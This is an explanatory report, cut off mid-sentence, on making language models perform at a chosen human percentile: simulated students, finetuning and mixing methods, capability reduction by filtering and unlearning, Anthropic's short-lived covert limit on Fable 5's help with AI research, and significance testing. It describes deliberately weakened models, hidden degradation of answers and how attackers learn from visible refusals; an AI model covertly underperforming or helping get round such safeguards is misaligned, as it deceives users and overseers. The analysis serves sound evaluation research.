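If a model's knowledge makes it worse at imitating students, a model that knows less might do better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classrooms answering 631 NAEP maths questions. They prompted each model to play students at NAEP's four achievement levels, in roughly realistic proportions: 25% below basic, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. Then they correlated the share of simulated students who got each question right with the share of real students who did.

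| Model | Model's own accuracy | Correlation, grade 4 | Correlation, grade 8 | Correlation, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Google's Gemma models simulated students best overall in tests by Acquaye and colleagues, who conclude that models weaker at maths are better at this. But something else about the Gemma models seems to matter more. Llama-3.1-8B is weaker than both Qwen models and did worse in every grade. Within the Gemma family, the stronger Gemma-3-27B, which gets 83% of the questions right, reached 0.72 in grade 8, against 0.61 for Gemma-2-9B.

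Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found a similarly uneven pattern when 13 models took the American licensing exam for physician assistants. They correlated the probability each model assigned to the correct option with the question's difficulty for real examinees. The correlation was highest for Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.39, and only 0.06 for two models with about 120 billion weights. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a useful simulated examinee needs enough skill for its errors to be meaningful, but not so much that it rarely makes any.

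These correlations also don't measure whether the simulated students perform at the same level as the real ones. If every simulated student scored 20 percentage points higher than the real one on every question, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Predicting the student instead of playing one

Jiang and colleagues' own method uses the model's knowledge instead of trying to hide it. They ask the model to describe a particular student in the third person and predict what that student will do next, which is easier if the model knows the right answer. In one example, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15, and the question asks for the average speed, which is 12. The student's record showed 80% accuracy overall but 43% on word problems. The model predicted that the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and then wrote an answer containing that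 mistake. The real student did get the question wrong, while all three role-playing prompts produced the correct answer.

This brought the simulated averages close to the real ones without any training. The simulated students averaged 82.8% on the Chinese questions, compared with 83.1% for real students, and 38.4% on ENEM, compared with 39.4%. They also ranked in roughly the right order, with correlations of about 0.7 between real and simulated accuracy.

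The simulated scores matched the real average better than the real spread. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the real and simulated ENEM students separately from weakest to strongest, accuracies at the same rank differed by 17 percentage points on average. Since the two groups had nearly equal averages, a gap that large means their scores were spread very differently, so the simulated student at the 90th percentile could be far from the real one.

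Predicting single answers is harder still. The simulated and real students were both right or both wrong on 75% of the Chinese questions. The real students got 83% right, so predicting that every answer was right would have matched them more often. For the ENEM answers, predicting that every answer was wrong would match about 61% of the time, and the model matched 63%.

Training a model to predict a student's answers doesn't limit the model's own ability, because it has to work out the right answer in order to predict a wrong one. Prediction may still be enough for a test-maker.

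### SMART: finetuning with ability as an input

In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) use adapters to finetune Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on real students' answers. The input contains the question, any accompanying passage, and the student's ability as a number, such as −0.8312. The model learns to produce the answer that this student wrote. This is skill conditioning, as in the chess model Maia-2, but with an IRT ability instead of a rating.

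After this first stage, the models wrote much more like students but often paid too little attention to the number. Scarlatos and colleagues think this is because ordinary finetuning treats all answers alike and gives no special weight to the requested ability. They added a second stage, direct preference optimization, which gives the model pairs of answers and adjusts its weights to make the preferred one more likely. To build a pair, they take a real answer with score y from a student of ability θ, and another student's answer to the same question with score y′. The first becomes the preferred answer if

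P(y | θ) − P(y′ | θ) > ε

where P is the probability that IRT gives to a score at that ability, and ε is a threshold that filters out close calls.

In the simplest form of IRT, a student with θ = −1 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0. If the student answered wrongly, the difference is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and the model learns to prefer that answer to other students' correct ones. If the student answered correctly, the difference is −0.46 and there is no pair. Every pair at this ability therefore trains the model to answer the question wrongly, although real students at this ability get it right about a quarter of the time. If this training goes far enough, the model will imitate a weak student who never answers such questions correctly, much as the chess network always plays the most likely move.

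Scarlatos and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One, from the testing organization Smarter Balanced, has about 85,000 short answers by 63,000 sixth-graders to 49 reading questions. The other, CodeWorkout, has 10,834 first attempts by 246 college students at 50 Java programming problems. The researchers held back some of the questions, had simulated students of many abilities answer them, and scored the answers with another trained model. The table shows results for the 3-billion-weight models. "Follows ability" is the rank correlation between the requested ability and the score, and "difficulty" is the correlation between estimated and real difficulty.

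| | Reading: follows ability | Reading: difficulty | Java: follows ability | Java: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Finetuned on real answers | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| SMART (both stages) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Among methods that estimated difficulty without simulating students, the best scores were 0.60 on reading and 0.25 on Java. These methods included a language model finetuned to predict difficulty, an average over the most similar known questions, and a prompted Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each test set had only about ten questions, so small differences in the difficulty columns don't mean much. The gains in following the requested ability are much larger and appear on both datasets.

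The reading result is weaker evidence than it looks because the dataset has only about 1.3 answers per student. A student's estimated ability therefore depends almost entirely on one or two scores, often including the score of the answer the model is learning to write. The model may have learned to write an answer that deserves a given score, which is easier than learning how a person of a given ability would do on a range of questions. The Java students averaged 44 answers each, so their abilities are much better measured, and the correlation for them is 0.56.

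IRT abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a user can already request a percentile from SMART by entering the matching ability, such as 1.28 for the 90th. But a rank correlation can't show whether the answers would then score the same as those of a student at the 90th percentile, for the same reason it couldn't for Acquaye and colleagues' classrooms.

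Such small models may also be unable to reach high ability targets. Even at high ability settings, SMART often only listed facts from the passage when asked to summarize its main idea. It occasionally repeated the passage or wrote something irrelevant. The simulated answers as a whole were easy to tell from real ones. On reading, SMART scored 0.17 on MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match, with 1 being a perfect match. Finetuning alone scored slightly higher, at 0.19.

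SMART represents a student by a single number. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trains each simulator on one real learner's records, then scores it on that learner's held-out records. This suits a tutoring company better than a developer targeting a percentile, because one person's habits don't represent everyone at that level.

### PS²: mixing a strong model with an error-trained one

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, set the level without training on any student's answers. They run two models at once, a strong one and a weak one that they have finetuned to make mistakes. At each step, PS² mixes the scores that the two models give to every possible next token:

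z(p) = (1 − p)·z_low + p·z_high

The answer comes from the weak model alone when p = 0 and from the strong model alone when p = 1. A developer can adjust p after training, as with the strength of Gan and colleagues' adapter.

The strong model was a Llama model with 3 or 8 billion weights, and the weak one had 1 billion. To teach the weak one to make mistakes, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong solutions of two kinds. In a conceptual error, the student misunderstands an idea, for instance by ignoring the minus sign in 12 ÷ (−4) and answering 3. In a procedural error, the student carries out the steps wrongly. GPT-4o made up these errors, and the real students may make different ones.

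As an invented example, suppose the strong model gives the right answer, −3, a score of 4 and the wrong answer, 3, a score of 1, while the weak model gives them 0 and 2. In the mixture, the right answer leads by 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Liu and colleagues always take the token with the highest score, so the simulated student gets this question wrong every time when p is below 0.4 and right every time when it is above. This threshold differs between questions, and accuracy rises as p passes more of the thresholds.

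To match a target score, they try evenly spaced values of p on a set of questions and keep the value that gives the closest accuracy.

| p | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 48% | 57% | 66% | 72% |

For a target of 60%, the nearest accuracy is 57%, at p = 0.6, so the model is 3 points too weak. Trying more values of p would narrow the gap. For a target of 80%, the nearest match is the unmodified strong model (p = 1), which is 8 points too weak, so a developer has to check the size of the gap as well as the chosen p.

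The study's targets were the average scores of real students at several proficiency levels. To aim at a percentile instead, a developer would only have to replace a group's average with the score of the student at that percentile.

Liu and colleagues tested PS² on 422 maths questions from the tutoring site Eedi, with 443,433 answers by 5,533 students, and on SciEntsBank, which has about 11,000 short answers to 197 science questions. They compared it with an unmodified model, with prompts that named a proficiency level, and with prompts that listed only part of the knowledge a question might need. On Eedi, the difficulty estimates from PS² correlated with real difficulty at 0.44 with the smaller strong model and 0.45 with the larger one, compared with 0.38 and 0.36 for the best prompts. Matching the students' scores helped only a little, since evenly spaced values of p with no targets gave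 0.43 and 0.40. With the smaller model, prompts that named a level did better than PS² on science questions from unfamiliar subjects (0.27 against 0.22).

When Liu and colleagues tested PS² with three, five or seven levels, a higher level always scored higher. With prompts, lower levels sometimes outscored higher ones, and when the prompts controlled the student's listed knowledge, the lowest level scored highest.

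The error training seems to matter less than the mixing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the error-trained model with the same small model without that training, the simulated science answers resembled real ones slightly more on one measure and less on two others.

To assess a percentile target, readers need the gap between the score requested and the score reached on questions not used to choose p. Liu and colleagues don't report this error, although Gan and colleagues do for their adapter. Liu and colleagues argue that the mixture gets steadily closer to the strong model as p rises, but this doesn't guarantee that accuracy also rises steadily, or that a value of p chosen on one set of questions gives the same accuracy on another.

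### Comparing people and models question by question

Two groups can have the same average score and still find different questions hard. In 2024, He-Yueya and colleagues proposed a measure called psychometric alignment to detect this. To compute it, they fit IRT separately to real and simulated people's answers and compare the resulting question difficulties. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, He-Yueya's group tried simulating people with groups of different models, finetuning and personas, and found that the best method depended on the dataset.

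Unmodified models tend to miss different questions than people do. Li and colleagues treated their models as a class of students and estimated how hard each question was for them. These estimates had a correlation with difficulty for people of 0.39 on SAT maths and only 0.13 on the medical exam. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, more than nine in ten models solved 70%. Adding random errors would lower such a model's score, but it would still solve many of those questions.

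Questions vary in difficulty and also in discrimination, which is how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Two questions may each be answered correctly by 60% of people, even though strong students nearly always solve one and success on the other is mostly luck. A model held to a percentile should resemble people at that level on both kinds of question.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested 42 models on 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. For each question, the exam's developers had measured the correlation between answering it correctly and the total score, which shows how well the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Chen and colleagues prompted every model to answer as a low, medium and high-proficiency test-taker, and once with no role, which gave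 them 168 simulated test-takers. They then calculated the same correlation from the simulated answers. Among questions written for the same level of English, the simulated and human values correlated at only 0.23. Asking the models directly how well a question would separate test-takers worked even worse, with a median correlation of 0.01.

Even the correlation of 0.23 came from differences between models. When Chen and colleagues used only the four versions of a single model, the average correlation was −0.006. Only 8 of the 42 models scored lowest in the low role and highest in the high role, and we would expect about 7 if the three scores fell in random order. On average, models scored just 0.56 percentage points higher in the high role than in the low one.

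Wrong answers showed a similar gap. The wrong options that many models chose also tended to be the ones many people chose, with a correlation of 0.32. But people of low and high ability choose different wrong options, and the correlation between models and people on that difference was 0.09. A group of models can therefore make plausible mistakes without making the mistakes of people at any particular ability level.

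Chen and colleagues tested only prompts, so training on real answers might do better. SMART's preference pairs at least teach the model that weak and strong students get different scores. Liu and colleagues could have checked PS² this way on Eedi, which records the option each student chose, but they used the dataset only for difficulty and overall accuracy.

### What a percentile of professionals would need

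None of these studies finetunes a model to a stated percentile of adults or professionals and then checks its score on new questions. SMART's Java experiment comes closest, because it finetunes on college students' work with measured ability as the input. However, it uses only 246 students in one programming course as its reference population, and it mainly checks whether a higher ability setting gives a higher score.

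The bodies that license professionals probably already hold much of the necessary data. More than 300 medical students answered each of the 667 medical questions that Li and colleagues used. The certifying body for American physician assistants gave Xiong and colleagues 528 questions with difficulties estimated by IRT from real examinees. Once questions are on such a scale, a developer can calculate a target for any set of n of them, including ones the model has never seen. Using the simplest form of IRT, it is the average probability of success at the target ability:

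T(θ) = (1/n) · Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − bᵢ)))

where bᵢ is the difficulty of question i. The developer would finetune on some questions, request the ability at the 90th percentile of examinees, and compare the model's score on the remaining questions with T. If the remaining questions had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in equal numbers, and examinees' abilities had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the target would be 75% for the 90th percentile and 50% for the average examinee.

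Training a model to match a chosen percentile requires the distribution of examinees' abilities as well as the difficulty of each question. The finetuning also needs individual answers linked to each person's ability, which exam bodies rarely release. The Cambridge dataset, for example, contains statistics for each question but no individual results. The data must also include enough people near the target percentile. Of 300 examinees, only 30 are between the 85th and 95th percentiles, so their success rate on a single question has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The questions held back for testing must be unpublished, since a model may have seen published ones in training.

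The records would also need to contain more than the answer letters people chose. Gan and colleagues' adapter lost accuracy on four-option questions simply by favouring one letter, and a model trained on examinees' choices might learn a similar shortcut. SMART avoids this because its students wrote sentences and code. For professionals, the equivalent would be case notes or experimental plans written by people of measured ability, with the mistakes left in.

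## What deliberately limited models can still do

Companies that limit a released model usually want to weaken one dangerous skill and keep the rest. In 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released models whose hacking skills they had reduced or left untrained, and Anthropic briefly limited one model's help with building AI. All of the models with weaker hacking skills could still do things that hardly any adult can, so they are far above the average person at hacking. But their developers compared them only with other models, so we don't know where they would rank among security professionals.

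### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes documents and exercises on a subject from the training data, so the model never learns from them. A developer can't apply it to a finished model, and trying a stricter filter means repeating the training. Filtering is therefore a poor way to reach an exact score, whereas a developer using an adapter can try ten strengths in an afternoon.

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. The material was in the data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and finetuning) and among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot kept the general programming content.

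Moonshot also tested a similar version without these measures. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of filtering from other changes between models. Filtering doubled the failure rate. However, the previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations.

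NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in tests by the US and British governments, even that predecessor, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. An untrained adult would presumably get stuck near the start.

Filtering probably had a small effect because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. A model that can work out what a program does can often work out how it might fail. The News International mentions filtering only in the later training stages, so the model may also have learned a lot about security in pretraining.

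Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit is relative to the best existing models, so it rises whenever they improve. Moonshot has also published the weights, which lets other people train the model further, so filtering is useful only if the skill is hard to restore.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is finetuning that removes knowledge or a skill from a finished model. The developer collects one set of examples for the model to forget, such as hazardous virology, and another for it to keep, such as general biology. The simplest version trains the model to minimize

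L = L_keep − λ·L_forget

where each L is the model's average prediction error on one set, and λ sets how much weight the forgetting gets. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly.

This formula has no lower bound. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Further training can therefore always lower L by making the model even worse on the forget set, and it may damage the rest of the model's knowledge. To avoid this, developers stop early or train towards a fixed target, such as equal probabilities for all the options.

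A model that assigns equal probability to every answer on four-option questions scores about 25%. That is a sensible target for knowledge that nobody should get from the model. A score far below 25% would show that the model still had the knowledge.

A percentile target would usually fall between the model's original score and chance. A developer could save copies of the model during unlearning and keep the one closest to the target score. But the total score wouldn't show which questions the model could no longer answer. Gan and colleagues' adapter reached its target scores by favouring the letter D, and unlearning might also reach the target through a shortcut.

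The main side effect is that the model loses related skills. Much of what a virologist knows is also ordinary medicine, and the keep set protects only the parts the developer thought to include. If the developer left out a neighbouring subject such as vaccine production, the model could get worse at it without anyone noticing until a user asked about it.

### Claude Opus 4.7

In its launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills, meaning to reduce them more than its other skills. It doesn't say how large the effect was or whether it used filtering, unlearning or something else.

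The test results are consistent with a selective reduction. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from 53.4% for the previous model, Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. On CyberGym, which tests hacking skill by having a model reproduce known flaws in real software, the score hardly changed, going from 74% to 73%, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards).

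We would normally expect a model that gets much better at programming to get somewhat better at hacking too. But we have no scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so we can't tell how much the reduction limited its hacking ability. The two skills might have improved at different rates even without it.

The reduction clearly left a lot of skill in place. The later system card for Opus 4.8 compares several models with their safeguards switched off. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the CyberGym flaws, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic's most powerful class that only selected organizations could use. The gap was much larger on a test of writing working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of software. Given known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. Mythos Preview is a generally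 stronger model, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the reduction.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic took a more passive approach with Opus 5, released in July 2026. It didn't deliberately train the model on hacking tasks, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The table compares Opus 5 with the previous Opus model and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, all without safeguards.

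| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage simulated operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. On Firefox, Opus 5 turned 131 of its 218 partial successes (60%) into working exploits, while Mythos 5 turned 221 of 225 (98%). The missing training may explain the gap in exploitation, or Mythos 5 may be better at long, difficult tasks of any kind.

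Compared with Opus 4.8, the share of attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4% in one generation. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvement. Leaving a subject out of the training doesn't hold a skill at a fixed level if the model can build that skill from others.

The gap at exploiting flaws also mostly disappeared in a more realistic test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack from start to finish. It completed the first in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On the second, which has some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It didn't complete the third, an industrial system, but got further on average than Mythos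 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security.

An evaluator who used only the Firefox test would conclude that Opus 5 was safely below Mythos 5. A developer who requires a model to stay a certain distance below another model therefore has to specify the tasks used to compare them, just as a developer who sets a percentile has to specify the population.

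### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limit

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with extra safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. When a classifier (a program that sorts requests by topic) detected a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 and the user saw a notice.

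Anthropic initially chose to limit Fable 5's help with building the most advanced AI models without showing users that it was doing so. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective through methods such as changing the prompt, steering, or finetuning a small number of weights. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes its behaviour in one direction. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and said that it wanted to avoid speeding up competitors with weaker safeguards.

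This was a deliberately limited model in commercial use, but the passage doesn't specify how much less effective it would be. An outsider would have struggled to find out. With 0.03% of requests affected, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one in four chance of including at least one. An evaluator could ask specifically about AI development, but wouldn't know which answers the limit had weakened.

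Anthropic (2026) reports that early prototypes of the method caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company treated as possible signs of distress in the model. It says the launched version didn't increase such signs, but that leaves open whether this version still had some of the reasoning failures.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several researchers who objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

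The essay on silent safeguards argues that users can't report a false alarm they never see, so Anthropic would lose the feedback that had made its earlier classifiers more accurate. Safety researchers also couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the limit, and some hesitated to use the model at all. The best argument for secrecy, also given in the essay, is that people who try to get around a safeguard often run thousands of automated attempts and learn from each visible refusal, but they learn little from an answer that is slightly worse than usual. The essay notes that, by this argument, Anthropic should also have hidden its limits on hacking.

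Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy the next day. Under the new policy, recorded in the system card's change log for June 11, flagged requests about building AI also go to an Opus model, and the user is notified. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they choose the fallback. Anthropic warned that the new version might flag more harmless requests. One commenter on the essay reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper, and said the work was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

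Sending requests flagged by a classifier to a weaker model avoids the unnatural mistakes of a finetuned one, because the weaker model itself writes the answers. The limit fails when the classifier misses a request, and its level depends on which model answers. Anthropic specified the most recent Opus model. Six weeks later that was Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research skills. If the company kept the rule, flagged requests would go to a model about as good at this work as Mythos 5, the model the rule was meant to limit.

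### What ordinary users lose

The fallback also shows how limiting one skill can reduce performance on other tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so ordinary programming was almost unaffected. On Terminal-Bench, which tests coding work at the command line, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. With 445 attempts per model, each score has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

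Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, another programming test, because the hacking classifiers block its main task, rebuilding a program without seeing the source code. For Opus 5, the company allowed one skill it had previously blocked, finding flaws in source code, because programmers need it to fix their own software.

None of these limits brings a model down near the level of an average person at everyday work. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the science exam GPQA Diamond, where the better of two groups of experts scored 81.2%. Fable 5 should do about as well as Mythos 5 on questions that its classifiers don't flag.

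### Comparing the remaining skill with people

The average adult is a strange target for a skill as rare as hacking. If 99% of adults would score zero on the Firefox test, the scores at the 50th and 90th percentiles are both zero. A model that scored zero would have a percentile rank of 49.5, counting half of the ties. A developer who wanted a model with an average adult's hacking skill would therefore have to remove the skill completely, which is what unlearning tries to do.

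None of the models described above has close to zero capability. Even Opus 4.7 produced working exploits in 3 of 250 attempts, and it reproduced nearly three-quarters of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark.

Safeguards limit what the public can get from these models. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. Neither made any progress on Firefox. A default user of Opus 4.8 got little more help with these tasks than an average person could have given. But the safeguards lowered only the models' performance, not their capability, and Anthropic lifts the safeguards for security professionals it has approved.

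Comparing the models with professionals is harder. The UK AI Security Institute grades some of its hacking tasks by the kind of person who could do them, from non-expert to expert, but it doesn't use these grades in its findings on Opus 5. Anthropic compares the model's hacking results only with those of other models. The grades would allow a rough comparison at best, because a model that solves half of the expert tasks could be better than most experts or worse than nearly all of them, depending on how many a typical expert solves in the same time.

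Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by reference to human expertise. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known type of weapon. It reaches the upper one if it can replace one of a few world-leading specialists in developing a new type. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past the lower threshold but not the upper. The range between them is so wide that it could include both a model with the skill of a virologist at the 60th percentile and one with the skill of a virologist at the 95th.

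The company also judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers at AI research and development, so the hidden limit on Fable 5 weakened a skill at which the full model was already behind them. But those engineers are a highly selected group, and most adults couldn't design the systems that train an AI model.

A proper human comparison for hacking seems feasible. The Firefox test gives a model five attempts at each of 50 starting points and grades each attempt as no progress, partial progress or a working exploit. Security professionals could attempt the same tasks with the same tools and a fixed time limit. A few dozen would be enough for a rough estimate of the median, though estimating the 90th percentile would take many more.

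## Testing whether a model sits at its target percentile

Suppose people score 60% on average on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a developer has finetuned a model to match the average adult. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the 50th percentile is 60% and the 90th is 60 + 1.28 × 12, or about 75.4%. The model gets 61% of 1,000 new questions right, which would put it at the 53rd percentile, but 1,000 questions are too few to tell whether this model is average.

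### What a percentile point is worth

Five percentile points equal about 1.5 points of score at the median and about 3.4 near the 90th percentile. People crowd together in the middle of a bell curve, so a small gain there overtakes many of them. One percentile point is worth

0.01 × σ / φ(z)

points of score, where σ is the standard deviation and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z standard deviations from the average. The height is 0.40 at the median and 0.18 at the 90th percentile. Because it keeps falling, a model at the 90th percentile has to gain 4.4 points to reach the 95th, but only has to lose 2.9 to drop to the 85th.

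### Error from questions, runs and people

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points around 60%, the developer needs

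n = 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.015)² ≈ 4,100 questions.

| | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | 60% | 75.4% |
| Score equal to five percentile points | 1.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Questions for a 95% interval of that size either way | 4,100 | 620 |
| Standard error from testing 100 people | 5 percentile points | 3 percentile points |

The model that scored 61% on 1,000 questions has an interval from 58% to 64%, or from the 43rd percentile to the 63rd.

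The formula assumes that questions are independent. An evaluator learns less from ten questions about one passage than from ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the one passage may miss all ten. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one from the formula. An evaluator needs nine times as many questions to make up for a factor of three.

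The formula is also unreliable on short tests. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that evaluators should use other methods for short tests.

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The standard error above already includes this randomness, and averaging several runs reduces its contribution. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging two runs then cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

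How much repeated runs help depends on the task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, results on individual questions were more consistent when the models read data from small tables than when they judged whether arguments were valid. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the argument task, while extra questions would help more on the table task.

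Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but it can change the score, as it did for the chess networks. In Miller's true-or-false example, a temperature of 0 raises the model's average from 67% to 75%. On the invented test, that increase would move the model from the 71st percentile to the 89th.

The norm sample also adds error. If the developer tests 100 people and half of them score below the model, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentile points. Fitting a bell curve to their scores would reduce it to about four. With 1,000 questions and 100 people, the errors from the two samples combine to about seven percentile points, so the 95% interval for the model runs from about the 39th percentile to the 67th.

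People's scores also include luck. If each person took a different set of 100 questions, the score of someone with a long-run average of 60% would vary by about 5 points between sets. Without that luck, the spread of people's scores would be about 11 points instead of 12. A model with a long-run score of 75.4% would then be at the 92nd percentile of people's underlying skill, instead of the 90th. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that we can't average this luck away by retesting people on the same questions, because they remember their earlier answers.

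### When people and the model take the same test

If the model and the people it is compared with take the same fixed test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers everyone's scores. The model's percentile on that test is then uncertain only because of the model's randomness and the size of the norm sample. But a developer who promises "average at biology" is making a claim about biology questions in general, so the choice of questions still matters. NIST reports that some pairs of models differed significantly on the exact questions in the science exam GPQA Diamond, but not on the wider set of questions it represents. Wang mentions the driving theory test as an exception, because its questions are published and the goal is to know those particular questions.

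Giving the model the same questions as people can still reduce the error, because the evaluator can subtract the share of people who got each question right from the model's result on it. Suppose people's success rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model has the same chance of success as people on every question. The variance of each result then falls from 0.24 to 0.20, and the number of questions needed falls from 4,100 to 3,400. Averaging ten independent runs per question would reduce that number to about 340.

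That large saving requires a model whose chances of success match people's. If the questions it got right had nothing to do with what people find easy, the subtraction would add noise, and a single run would need 4,800 questions. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness between runs usually causes more error than the choice of questions, so repeated runs help a lot. But models resemble each other more than they resemble people, so repeated runs may help less when comparing a model with people.

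### Why "not significantly different" proves little

The model's score of 61% is 1 point above the human average, with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the difference isn't significant on a standard test. This doesn't show that the model is average, because the test might have missed a real difference.

A shorter test makes the problem worse. On 100 questions, no score from 51% to 69% is significantly different from 60%, yet 51% is at the 23rd percentile and 69% is at the 77th. A developer could therefore report that almost any model is "not significantly different from the average person" by asking it very few questions.

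Researchers make this mistake often. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of these articles relied on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one that stores its weights less precisely to save memory) was as good as the original. None of the researchers who made these claims had stated in advance how large a difference would count as equivalent.

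Even when two models' total scores really match, the models can differ on many individual problems. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems, averaging over five repetitions. The versions scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but on more than 17% of the problems one was right and the other wrong.

### The equivalence test

To show that a model is average, a developer has to agree on a band before testing and then rule out everything outside it. Lakens recommends two one-sided tests. If the band runs from L to U, the model scores s, and the standard error is SE, the model passes at the usual 5% level if

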